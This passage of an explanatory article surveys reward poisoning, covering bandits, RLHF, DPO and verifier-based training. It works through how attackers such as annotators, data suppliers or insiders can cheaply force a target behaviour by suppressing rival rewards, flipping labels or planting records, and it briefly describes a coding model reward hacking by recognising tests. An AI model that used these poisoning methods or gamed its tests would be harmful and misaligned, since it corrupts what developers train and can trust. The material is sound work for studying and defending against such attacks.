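# Reward poisoning: what it costs to force a behaviour on a learner, and whether model training can detect it

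## Rewards, learners and where a reward can be altered

Reward poisoning means altering the rewards, preference labels or scored tasks that a machine-learning system trains on, in order to change what the system learns. Whoever alters them is the attacker, and the behaviour the attacker wants is the target behaviour. An accidental alteration, such as one caused by a bug in the code that computes scores, is a fault and has no attacker.

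Any system that learns from scores is open to reward poisoning, including an online shop that ranks products by customer ratings. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) cites Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews. Companies also train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on rewards. But most theorems on reward poisoning concern much smaller learners, and the field's vocabulary comes from them.

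### Bandits, regret and exploration

A bandit is a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the one it picked. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news website that must choose which headline to show each visitor. Suppose the site has three headlines, and half of all visitors would click on A, 40 per cent on B and 20 per cent on C, but the site does not know these rates. Each visitor is one round, a click is a reward of 1, and no click is a reward of 0. In the basic model, the rates never change and each visitor's click is independent of the others.

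Regret is the reward a learner loses, over all rounds, compared with always choosing the best arm. If μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, μ⋆ the average of the best arm, and aₜ the arm the learner picks in round t, then regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·μ⋆ − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

If the site shows A to 900 visitors, B to 70 and C to 30, its regret is 70 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.3, or 16 clicks. Some regret is unavoidable, because a site that only showed A could not learn whether B was better. Trying out arms to learn about them is called exploration, and bandit algorithms differ mainly in how much they explore and when.

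The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With K arms and an exploration rate ε, *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives it as

P(pick arm i) = 1 − ε + ε/K for the arm with the highest average reward so far, and ε/K for every other arm

With three headlines and ε at 0.1, the site shows the current leader about 93 per cent of the time. If ε stays at 0.1, the site keeps losing about 13 clicks in every thousand rounds, even after it has correctly identified A as the best headline. Theorists therefore usually let ε shrink over time. If ε is proportional to 1/t, with a well-chosen constant, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) reviews this result.

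The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, explores less blindly. It gives each arm a bonus for being little tried and picks the arm with the highest total. In the version that Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, and Zeng and colleagues both study, the total for arm i in round t is

UCBᵢ(t) = average reward of arm i so far + 3σ·√(log t / Nᵢ)

where Nᵢ is the number of times the learner has tried the arm and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. Take the counts above, set σ to 0.5, which is valid for rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose the observed averages match the true rates. The totals after 1,000 rounds are 0.63 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.92 for C. UCB would show C next, the worst headline of the three, because thirty showings are too few to rule it out.

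Both rules use only the number of times each arm has been tried and its average reward. Anyone who can change the rewards can change those averages. Because a good learner rarely tries weak arms, an attacker may need to change only a few rewards to steer a bandit.

### What it means to force a target

Theorems on reward poisoning describe how a quantity grows with the number of training rounds, T. A quantity is O(log T) if it is at most a constant times log T once T is large enough. It is Ω(log T), read "omega", if it is at least a positive constant times log T once T is large enough, and Θ(log T) if both hold. It is o(T) if its ratio to T shrinks towards zero as T grows.

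Over T rounds, a cost of T^(2/3) is o(T), usually called "sublinear", whereas a cost of 1% of T is not. At a million rounds, both equal 10,000. At a billion rounds, the first is a million, or 0.1% of the total, while the second is still 1%. "Sublinear" therefore describes only long-run growth, and it leaves out constants. An O(log T) cost with a large enough constant can exceed what any real attacker could manage in a training run of realistic length.

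Jun and colleagues use this notation to define a successful attack. Their attacker sits between the world and the learner. In each round the attacker sees which arm the learner picked and what reward the world produced, and may pass on a different reward. The attacker chooses a target arm that is not the best one, and succeeds if the learner picks it in T − o(T) rounds, on average or with high probability. The learner may still pick other arms, but only in a vanishing share of rounds. The attacker also tries to keep the total change to the rewards as small as possible. In the headline example, an attacker promoting C would succeed if the site ended up showing C to nearly everyone, even if it still tested A and B from time to time.

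### States and policies

In a bandit problem, today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's situation. A Markov decision process drops that restriction. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions: it assigns to each state a probability for every available action. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that maximises the expected value of

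r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature. The room's physics determines the transitions. An attacker in this setting would aim for a target policy, which covers the choices in every state, whereas a bandit attacker needs only a target arm. Changing the reward in one state can also change what the learner does in other states, because an action's value includes the rewards it leads to.

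The contextual bandit falls between the two. The learner sees a new situation each round, such as a visitor's location, and picks an arm to suit it, but the choice does not affect which situation comes next. Much of the work on language models treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the arm. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) instead treats text generation as a Markov decision process, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far.

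### From preference labels to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers to instructions, and is then trained with rewards. The older method of training with rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which begins with people comparing responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public data set in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer. The record of that choice is called a preference label.

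Next, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the standard assumption is

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as likely as possible, so a reversed label pushes the two scores in the wrong direction. It can also shift the scores of responses nobody compared, because one network produces all the scores.

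The last step is the policy update. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, in small steps. The aim is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π, π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first has moved from the second. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

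Different people can alter different parts of this process. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider a dishonest annotator, who decides the label but cannot change the prompt or the two responses. A supplier who sells or publishes ready-made preference data can write all of these. An insider at the company could instead alter the reward model, or the scores before they reach the policy update. A bug can do the same damage by accident, for example by swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" columns of a file.

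Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the reward model. Its derivation starts from the objective above, whose best solution has a known form: the probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the policy, as β·log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting the result into the preference formula leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on the labelled pairs:

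loss = −log P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻), with β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) in place of r(x, y)

An annotator or data supplier has the same point of access as in RLHF, but there is no separate reward model to tamper with or inspect. The labels affect the language model directly.

### Rewards from automatic checks

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judgement with a verifier, a program or model that checks an answer and issues the reward. Training with these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two common kinds of verifier. One compares a mathematical answer with a reference answer, and the other runs generated code in an isolated environment.

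The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the dominant choice for reasoning models. The model writes a group of answers to the same task, and the verifier scores each. What counts in the update is how an answer did compared with the rest of its group, its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

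Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a task, and two are right and score 1 while the rest score 0. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong but the verifier passes one by mistake, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.65, more than a right answer got in the first group. If the other seven had been right, the same mistake would have made all eight scores equal, and the model would have learned nothing from the task. The effect of a single false reward therefore depends on the other scores in the group, and is greatest where the model otherwise fails.

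Guo and colleagues consider a data supplier who contributes tasks and reference answers but cannot change the verifier. Someone who writes or maintains the verifier controls what counts as passing for every task it checks. Bugs in the verifier can also alter rewards. For example, it might reject correct answers in an unusual format or report success when a test crashed.

### User feedback and the reward pipeline

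People who use a chatbot can also supply rewards. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the previous month's ChatGPT update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A user controls the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the response. Someone with many accounts controls many ratings. The company filters and weights the clicks, so an insider or a fault at that stage could affect all of them at once.

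A reward can also be altered on its way from where it arises to where training uses it. Jun and colleagues mention two weak spots in large systems that use bandits: when software matches a reward to the action that earned it, and when the matched records are transferred to the module that updates the policy. Language-model training has similar steps, and an attacker who alters rewards there doesn't need to pose as an annotator or a user.

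### Four units of attack cost

"Cheap" means little until one knows what the attacker is paying in. Four units are common, and each suits a different kind of access.

| Unit | What it counts | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The sum of the absolute changes to rewards | Someone who intercepts numerical rewards |
| Altered rounds | Rounds in which the reward changed at all | The same, where each intervention carries a risk or a price |
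| Flipped labels | Preference labels reversed, with prompts and responses left alone | An annotator |
| Injected records | Fake records added to the genuine ones | Fake users or a data supplier |

Jun and colleagues measure contamination, the total amount by which an attacker changes the rewards. If rewards can take any value, an attacker could use 200 units of contamination in a single round by lowering one reward by 200. If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, the same contamination must be spread over at least 200 rounds. A theorem that allows rewards of any size can therefore make an attack appear to need fewer altered rounds than it would in a system with star ratings or pass-or-fail checks.

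Kusaka and colleagues count flipped labels, though their theory also lets the attacker shift a label's probability by a fraction, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. Flipping changes existing records, whereas injection adds fake records and leaves every genuine one in place, so the fake records have to outweigh the real ones. Zeng and colleagues count the number of injected records because this is closer to what fake reviews cost, since a seller pays the same for each review whatever its star rating. Their attacker can add records only before the learner goes into service, and each reward must be one that a real customer could have given.

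The units cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. Converting a count into a share, for example, requires the size of the data set, because 500 injected records are 5 per cent of 10,000 but 0.05 per cent of a million.

### Poisoning and reward hacking

A learner can pick up bad behaviour from rewards that nobody has altered. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a policy may exploit weaknesses in a reward model that captures human preferences imperfectly. The KL term keeps the model close to its starting point, partly to guard against this.

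A coding model might receive a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests. If the model learns to write programs that recognise the tests and print the expected outputs, it is reward hacking. The verifier worked as designed, but passing the tests was a poor measure of whether the code worked. If a data supplier has rewritten the tests so that a particular insecure program passes, the reward has been poisoned. If the test runner reports a pass whenever it runs out of memory, the cause is a fault. Honest disagreement between annotators also produces labels that another annotator would have reversed, but it is not hacking, poisoning or a fault.

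Reward poisoning and reward hacking can overlap in a single training run. Poisoned labels may leave a reward model with a weakness, which policy training then exploits as it would an accidental one. An investigator may be unable to tell from the model's behaviour alone whether the weakness was planted, and would need an independent record of what the reward should have been.

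## Why steering a bandit costs so little

A good bandit learner rarely tries arms that look weak, so an attacker who makes every other arm look weaker than the target arm rarely needs to alter a reward. Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker can control nearly every choice of two common learners while altering rewards by a total amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

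### Lowering every other arm

On the news site described earlier, half of all visitors would click on headline A, 40 per cent on B and 20 per cent on C. Suppose an attacker who wants the site to show C knows these rates and can erase clicks before the site records them. The attacker erases four in five of A's clicks and three in four of B's, and leaves C's alone. A and B now both appear to have a click rate of 10 per cent. The recorded clicks are what they would be if C really were the best headline, so the site's algorithm settles on C.

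Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack, because the attacker knows the true averages. Whenever the learner picks an arm i other than the target, the attacker subtracts

max(μᵢ − μ_target + m, 0)

from the reward, where m is a small positive margin. An arm that is already at least m worse than the target needs no change.

The learner's own regret guarantee limits how much the attacker has to alter. The altered rewards still come from fixed distributions, so a learner whose regret is guaranteed to be at most c·log T keeps that guarantee on the altered problem. There, every non-target arm is at least m worse than the target, so each pick of one adds at least m to the regret, and the learner can make at most c·log T / m such picks. The attacker alters rewards only in those rounds, each by at most the largest gap plus m, so total contamination is O(log T).

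Suppose the site shows A and B 500 times each over a million visitors during the attack. The attacker erases about 0.4 × 500 + 0.3 × 500 = 350 clicks. The site shows C to almost everyone and loses about 300,000 clicks, or 0.3 per visitor, compared with showing A.

### Why raising the target costs more

The attacker could instead add fake clicks to C. Turning half of C's non-clicks into clicks would raise its apparent rate from 20 to 60 per cent, enough to beat A, and would take an average of 0.4 fake clicks per showing. But if the attack works, the site shows C to nearly every visitor, so the attacker would need nearly 400,000 fake clicks over a million visitors.

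The attacker also can't stop once C is in the lead. The site's average for C includes every showing, and genuine clicks at 20 per cent would gradually pull it back down. To hold that average at 0.5 or above after N showings, the attacker must have added at least 0.3 × N clicks in total. Since N is close to T in a successful attack, the cost grows linearly with T. In simulations by Jun and colleagues, the cost also grew linearly when the attacker pushed the target up, but only logarithmically when the attacker dragged the other arm down.

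This comparison applies to an online attacker, who alters rewards while the learner runs. In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026), Zeng and colleagues show that an attacker who can only plant records before deployment does best by using a substantial share of the budget to promote the target. The next section covers that case.

### Attacking without knowing the averages

A real attacker wouldn't know the click rates in advance, so choosing a fixed amount to subtract from every non-target reward would be a guess. Jun and colleagues prove that this attack succeeds only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between the target and a better arm. A smaller amount leaves a better arm in the lead, while guessing far too high changes the rewards more than necessary.

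The attacker can do better by estimating, because the attacker sees each reward before altering it and can keep a clean record that the learner lacks. Jun and colleagues use a standard error bound. If the learner has tried an arm N times, the clean average of those N rewards lies within

β(N) = σ·√((2/N)·log(π²KN²/(3δ)))

of the true average. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all K arms and all rounds at once. The bound shrinks as N grows, so the attacker's estimates improve during the attack.

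Against epsilon-greedy, the attacker acts only when the learner picks a non-target arm. It then lowers the reward just enough to bring the learner's average for that arm down to the target's current average minus 2β(N_target). The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the target's average later falls from β above its true mean to β below it. Even then, the other arm's average stays below the target's until the learner next tries that arm.

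As a result, the learner picks the target whenever it follows its averages, and tries other arms only when it explores at random. If its exploration rate is proportional to 1/t, each arm gets a number of random tries proportional to log T. Write Δᵢ for the amount by which arm i truly beats the target, or zero if it does not. The contamination is then of order

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …)·log T + σK·√(log T)

leaving out factors of log log T. In one simulation with two arms, a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, the learner picked the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack. Without the attack, it picked that arm six times.

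UCB needs a slightly different attack. Its bonus for neglected arms keeps growing with log t, so a small deficit in the averages will not keep an arm out for long. The attacker therefore holds each non-target average below the target's by 2β(N_target) plus a fixed margin m. UCB returns to arm i only when the arm's bonus outweighs that margin:

3σ·√(log t / Nᵢ) > m, or equivalently Nᵢ < 9σ²·log t / m²

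The learner picks each non-target arm i at most 2 + (9σ²/m²)·log T times. This bound allows for the first few rounds, in which UCB tries every arm once and the attacker does nothing. The attacker's average cost per pick of arm i is at most Δᵢ + m + 4β(Nᵢ), where 4β(Nᵢ) covers estimation error. Multiplying the two bounds and summing over the non-target arms gives the cost in Jun and colleagues' theorem for UCB.

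### A worked example

Take two arms, where the better one beats the target by 0.5. Let the noise σ be 0.1, the margin m 0.1, the failure probability δ 0.05 and the number of rounds a million. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.816, and 9σ²/m² is 9, so UCB picks the better arm at most

2 + 9 × 13.816 = 126.3

times, which means 126. The theorem's bound on contamination has two parts. The gap and the margin contribute 126.3 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 75.8. The estimation error contributes

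0.1 × √(32 × 126.3 × log(π² × 2 × 126.3² / 0.15)) = 0.1 × √(32 × 126.3 × 14.56) = 24.3

The total is 100.1, so with probability at least 95 per cent, contamination of about 100 is enough to make UCB choose the worse arm in all but 126 of a million rounds. The attacker changes rewards by an average of 0.0001 per round, a thousandth of the noise. The learner loses about 500,000 in reward, or 5,000 for every unit of contamination. Raising the target arm's reward by 0.6 per round instead would have required contamination of nearly 600,000.

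A larger margin makes the attack cheaper still, as the same formula shows:

| Margin m | Most picks of the better arm | Most contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 126 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 7.6 |

With a larger margin, the attacker has to change the reward more on each pick but has far fewer picks to change, because their number falls with the square of the margin. Jun and colleagues saw this in simulations, where a large change near the start made the target look best for many rounds. In one run of ten million rounds, UCB picked the target in all but two.

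But with a margin of 1.0, the attacker must push the better arm's average reward more than 1 below the target's. No attacker can do that if the rewards are clicks, worth either 0 or 1. The minimum amount an attacker must change the rewards to steer UCB therefore depends on whether the rewards have a lower limit.

### The least an attacker must spend

Jun and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the run's length in advance can reduce the cost to order Kσ·√(log T) by using a margin proportional to σ·√(log T). They left open whether an attacker who does not know the length could match this, and whether any attack could do better. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) settled both questions for UCB, up to factors of log log T.

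Zuo's attacker uses a margin that grows exponentially with the number of times the learner has picked the arm. In the expanded version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), the margin after N picks is 3σ·e^N. After about ½·log log T picks, it exceeds any bonus UCB can give the arm before round T. For a million rounds, that is 1.3, which rounds up to two picks. In Zuo's simulations, UCB never picked the better arm more than twice. With a gap of 1 and noise of 0.1, Zuo's attack needed contamination of 2.4, compared with 129.4 for Jun and colleagues' attack. With noise of 1, the figures were 15.9 and 241.7.

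No attack on UCB can do much better. Consider the last round in which UCB picks the target. By then UCB has tried the target so often that its bonus is close to zero, while the better arm, with N tries, has a bonus of 3σ·√(log T / N). For the target to win, the attacker must have lowered the better arm's average by about the gap Δ plus that bonus. Lowering an average of N rewards by that amount takes contamination of

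N·(Δ + 3σ·√(log T / N)) = N·Δ + 3σ·√(N·log T)

This is smallest when N is 1, and even then it is of order √(log T). Noise in the averages changes the constants but not the order. Zuo proves upper and lower bounds of this order for Thompson sampling, which draws a random value around each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest draw.

Epsilon-greedy is harder to steer in this setting because the attacker cannot prevent random exploration. The learner still tries the better arm a number of times proportional to log T, however low that arm's average falls. The attacker must lower the average reward from those tries by at least the gap Δ, so the contamination is at least of order Δ·log T. Zuo suggests that UCB, arguably the most popular bandit algorithm, may also be the easiest to exploit.

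That ranking depends on rewards having no lower bound. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) requires every reward to lie between 0 and 1, both before and after the attack. Under this restriction, an attack on UCB needs contamination of order log T, because UCB keeps returning to every arm whatever rewards it observes.

Rangi and colleagues' version of UCB gives an arm with N tries a bonus of √(8·log t / N). Suppose that, at some point after round t/2, the learner has tried an arm fewer than log(t/2) times. Even if that arm has only ever given rewards of 0, its average plus bonus exceeds √8, or about 2.83. An arm with more than 8·log t tries has an average of at most 1 and a bonus below 1, so UCB will not choose it while the neglected arm is available. The other arms soon pass 8·log t tries, and UCB has to try the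 neglected one again. Rangi and colleagues conclude that, once t is large enough, UCB has tried every arm at least log(t/2) times. With two arms, this guarantee starts at about 12,900 rounds. By a million rounds, it ensures at least 14 tries of each arm.

These tries protect the learner against very small attacks. Each arm's average includes at least log(t/2) rewards, so if the attacker's total contamination grows more slowly than log T, for example as (log T)^0.9, it shifts the average by less than the exploration bonus can absorb. The usual analysis of UCB then holds with slightly different constants, and regret stays sublinear.

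Zuo's bounds are consistent with those of Rangi and colleagues, because the attack that changes rewards less in total relies on reward values that the bounded setting forbids. With σ at 0.5 and a million rounds, cancelling UCB's bonus after a single try requires cutting one reward by the gap plus about 5.6. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the attacker must instead suppress the reward each time UCB returns to the arm. A reward of −5 from a click counter would also be easy to notice.

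In practice the difference between the two rates is small. At a million rounds, √(log T) is 3.7 and log T is 13.8. At a trillion, they are 5.3 and 27.6. A factor of this size matters less than the constants multiplying the rates, so a floor on rewards increases the total change an attacker must make to them, but that total remains small.

Rangi and colleagues also give an attack that matches their lower bound and is simpler than any of the others. The attacker replaces every non-target reward with 0 and needs to know neither the averages nor the learner's algorithm. Against a learner such as UCB, both the contamination and the number of altered rounds are at most of order

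(K − 1)·log T / μ_target²

The square in the denominator matters when the target has a low click rate. For headline C, with a click rate of 0.2, the factor on log T is 25 for each competing headline. For a target with a click rate of 0.01, it would be 10,000, because even a competitor with no clicks would look only slightly worse than the target.

### Attacks that work on any efficient learner

Changing the algorithm doesn't remove the vulnerability. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an online attack for an attacker who doesn't know the learner's algorithm and can lower rewards without limit. Each time the learner pulls a non-target arm, the attacker reduces the reward by the difference between that arm's average clean reward and the target's, plus an error margin β for each of the two arms. With high probability, this reduction is at least as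 large as the true gap, so the target becomes the best arm in the rewards the learner sees. If the learner achieves O(log T) regret, the attack succeeds with O(log T) contamination.

Liu and Shroff's attack works on any low-regret algorithm without knowing which one the learner uses, but this lack of knowledge raises its cost. In their simulations over 100,000 rounds, the attack cost slightly more than Jun and colleagues' when the learner used epsilon-greedy and much more when it used UCB. Zuo cites a more general result by He and colleagues, that if a learner's regret without an attack is R(T), some attacker with contamination of order R(T) can force it into linear regret.

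All these attackers see which arm the learner has picked before deciding what to change, so they can leave the reward unchanged when the learner picks the target. Liu and Shroff note that robust algorithms exist for the case where an attacker must fix the changes to every arm before the learner chooses.

### Learners built for hostile rewards

UCB and epsilon-greedy assume that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, which is no longer true under any attack. The adversarial bandit setting drops this assumption. Rewards can follow any sequence between two limits, even one designed to make the learner do badly, and regret is measured against the single arm that would have been best over the whole run. Exp3, the classic algorithm for this setting, keeps a weight for each arm and picks arms with probabilities proportional to the weights. Its regret over T rounds grows as √T.

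*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that even adversarial bandit algorithms can be poisoned. The paper assumes losses between 0 and 1, where 0 is best, and any learner whose regret over T rounds is of order T^α, with ½ ≤ α < 1. The attacker leaves the target arm's loss alone and sets every other arm's loss to 1. If the target's true loss is always at least ρ below 1, each non-target pick adds at least ρ to the regret on the altered losses. The learner can therefore make at most order T^α/ρ such picks, and the attacker's total contamination has the same limit.

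A learner can have low regret even while an attacker controls its choices. In an example from Ma and Zhou, one arm's loss is always 1 and the other's is lower by 1/√T. With a million rounds, the difference is 0.001 per round. If an attacker steered the learner to the worse arm every time, its total regret would be only 1,000, which is within the order of regret that Exp3 guarantees. A seller whose product is almost as good as a rival's could therefore capture all the recommendations without violating that guarantee.

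Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound: any attack that works on every learner with regret of order T^α must cost at least order T^α against some of them. Their proof uses a version of Exp3 that learns slowly. There are two arms with losses of 0 and 0.5, and the attacker wants the second. The learner starts by picking each arm with probability ½. Its learning rate η is T^(−α), times a constant that can be set to 1 here. In expectation, each unit of loss it observes on the first arm lowers that arm's probability by at most η. Driving the probability from ½ to nearly 0 therefore takes a total observed loss of about

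½ / η = ½·T^α

The first arm's true loss is always 0, so all of that loss is contamination. Over a million rounds, the contamination totals about 500 if α is 0.5 and about 126,000 if α is 0.9.

The bound applies to attacks that must work without knowledge of the learner. A particular learner with the same regret rate might be steered with much smaller changes to its losses, especially by an attacker who knows its algorithm. The bound also matches Ma and Zhou's attack only while the target's loss stays below 1 by a fixed margin. If the target's loss sometimes reaches 1, the worst possible value, making the other actions look worse is no longer enough, and the attacker must also lower the target's loss slightly. This reduction can shrink over time, so the total change to the losses remains sublinear, but it rises to order T^((1+α)/2). Whether a smaller total would suffice in that case is still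 an open question.

In experiments with losses of 0.5 for the target and 0 for the other arm, Exp3 picked the target in 1.5 per cent of a million rounds without an attack and 98.5 per cent with one. The contamination totalled about 14,500, or 0.01 per round. For UCB, the bound in the worked example was about 100 with the same gap and number of rounds, but the rewards there had no lower limit. Ma and Zhou also tested a version of Exp3 designed to withstand corrupted rewards. When it was set to assume an attack budget of T^0.9, the attack required contamination of about 368,000, and the learner picked the target in only 63 per cent of rounds.

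### Efficiency and exposure

Ma and Zhou remark that their attack requires less tampering with rewards and becomes more effective as the learner's regret rate improves. The same holds for ordinary bandits. A learner keeps regret low by avoiding arms that look bad, and the attacker does not need to alter the reward in rounds when the learner avoids them.

Under epsilon-greedy, the random exploration that loses the news site clicks also determines how many clicks an attacker must erase. Suppose the exploration rate ε stays at 0.1 for a million visitors. Random exploration then shows each headline about 33,300 times, and without an attack the site loses about 13,300 clicks as a result. An attacker promoting C must hold the averages of A and B down to 0.2 by erasing about 0.3 clicks per showing of A and 0.2 per showing of B, or about 16,700 in all.

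If ε is instead 30/t, capped at 1 for the first thirty visitors, random exploration shows each headline only about 114 times. Leaving aside mistakes caused by noisy early averages, the site loses about 46 clicks to exploration, and the attacker has to erase only about 57. Better exploration has cut both numbers by a factor of nearly 300.

A learner could stay hard to steer by continuing to explore at a fixed rate. Zuo proves that such a learner can collect nearly the best possible reward even under attack, provided the total contamination is sublinear. But the site in this example would lose 13,300 clicks per million visitors by exploring this way, whether or not anyone attacked it.

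## When steering becomes expensive or impossible

Most attackers in the previous section could intervene whenever the learner strayed from the target, and many could lower a reward without limit. They also dealt with unrelated arms. When one of these conditions fails, the cost can grow as a power of the number of rounds instead of its logarithm, or reach a fixed share of all rounds, and for some targets no low-cost attack exists.

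### Fake records before launch

A seller who buys reviews usually has no access to the shop's live system. Zeng and colleagues therefore let their attacker add fake records only to the log of past data that the learner starts from (a "warm start"). All later rewards are genuine. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm, the genuine log and the number of rounds to come.

Suppose a news site runs UCB for a million visitors, and an attacker wants it to show a headline that real visitors never click over two others. The attacker can add fake clicks on that headline to the log, but real showings dilute them. With n fake clicks and N real showings, the headline's average is n/(n + N). A thousand fake clicks start the average at 1, but it falls to 0.1 after 9,000 real showings and to about 0.001 after a million. Keeping the average at a small value ρ until the end of a run with T visitors takes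 about ρT fake clicks.

Burying the rivals looks cheaper, but it can't do the job alone. Fake non-clicks can bring a rival's average close to 0 and no lower, and UCB still adds its bonus of 3σ·√(log T / N) for a rival with N records. To keep the rival out, the attacker must make this bonus smaller than the target's average, which takes

N > 9σ²·log T / ρ²

records per rival. If the target's average sank to 0, only the bonuses would be left to compare. Each rival would then need about as many records as the target has, which is nearly a million.

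The attacker therefore has to promote the target as well, and looks for the ρ that minimises the combined cost for K headlines:

ρ·T + 9σ²·(K − 1)·log T / ρ²

With three headlines and σ at 0.5, the best ρ is about 0.05. The attacker needs roughly 50,000 fake clicks on the target and 12,500 fake non-clicks on each of the two rivals. That makes 75,000 fake records, or 7.5 per cent of a million visitors. For a billion visitors, the total rises to 8.6 million, but the share falls to 0.9 per cent.

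This cost grows as T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3). Zeng and colleagues prove that, when the target is this close to the lowest possible reward, no attack that makes UCB pick it in every round can have a lower cost in the long run, even by a constant factor. Two-thirds of the records have to go to the target, because raising ρ by 1 per cent increases the cost of promotion by 1 per cent and reduces the cost of suppression by 2 per cent. The total cost is lowest when the increase equals the reduction, which happens when promotion costs twice as much as suppression.

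Promoting a target takes far less poisoning if it already attracts some genuine clicks. If the attacker can rely on a click rate of 20 per cent, genuine clicks will keep the target's average up, and about 780 fake non-clicks per rival are enough. The total is then of order K log T, as in the online attacks. In this example, the target needs a genuine click rate of about 5 per cent for this to work, which is the value of ρ that the attacker would otherwise have to supply with fake clicks.

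But the attacker has to know that the target is popular. With only five genuine records of each headline in the log, the error bound on a click rate is about ±0.92, so a cautious attacker can't rule out a rate of 0 for the target and has to alter the rewards by the full amount.

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on film ratings, counting four stars or more as a reward of 1 and anything less as 0. Their target was *Glitter*, which had 11 such ratings out of 669, and its rivals were the most-rated films. After the attack, UCB picked *Glitter* in every round. When an online attacker instead set every rival's reward to 0, UCB still picked other films nearly half the time, with ten films and a million rounds. The logarithmic bound from the previous section is of little use here, because *Glitter*'s average reward is so low that 9σ²·log T / μ² comes to about 115,000 tries for each of the nine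 rivals, or more than a million in total.

When the target's average reward is near the minimum, epsilon-greedy takes fewer planted records to mislead than UCB. The opposite is true of online attacks with unlimited rewards, where UCB is easier to mislead. Epsilon-greedy tries each rival at random a limited number of times, and the attacker needs only enough fake zeros to outweigh those tries. If the exploration rate is proportional to 1/t, the attack takes on the order of √(T·K·log T) records, half of them on the target.

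All of these costs apply when the learner treats the whole log as reliable and the log contains few genuine records. Zeng and colleagues leave open how much an operator would gain by discounting or auditing old data. More genuine records make the averages harder to move, but they also shrink the exploration bonuses that the attacker has to suppress.

### From one arm to a whole policy

A target policy has to beat every other policy. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 others. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) prove in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that the attacker need only consider the 100 policies that differ from the target in a single state. If the target earns at least ε more per step than each of these, it beats every other policy by at least ε.

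Their learner maximises its long-run average reward per step, in an environment where every policy keeps visiting every state. Suppose the target policy averages 0.50, and a neighbour that takes action a in state s averages 0.52 and spends a tenth of its steps in s. Cutting the reward for a in s by 0.2 lowers the neighbour's average by 0.02 and removes its advantage. A slightly larger cut puts the target ahead. In general the attacker must cut the reward by

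χ(s, a) = max( (ρ_neighbour − ρ_target + ε) / μ(s), 0 )

where ρ now stands for a policy's average reward and μ(s) is the share of steps that the neighbour spends in s. If rewards have no lower limit, the attacker can always make these cuts, so there is no policy that the attacker cannot force.

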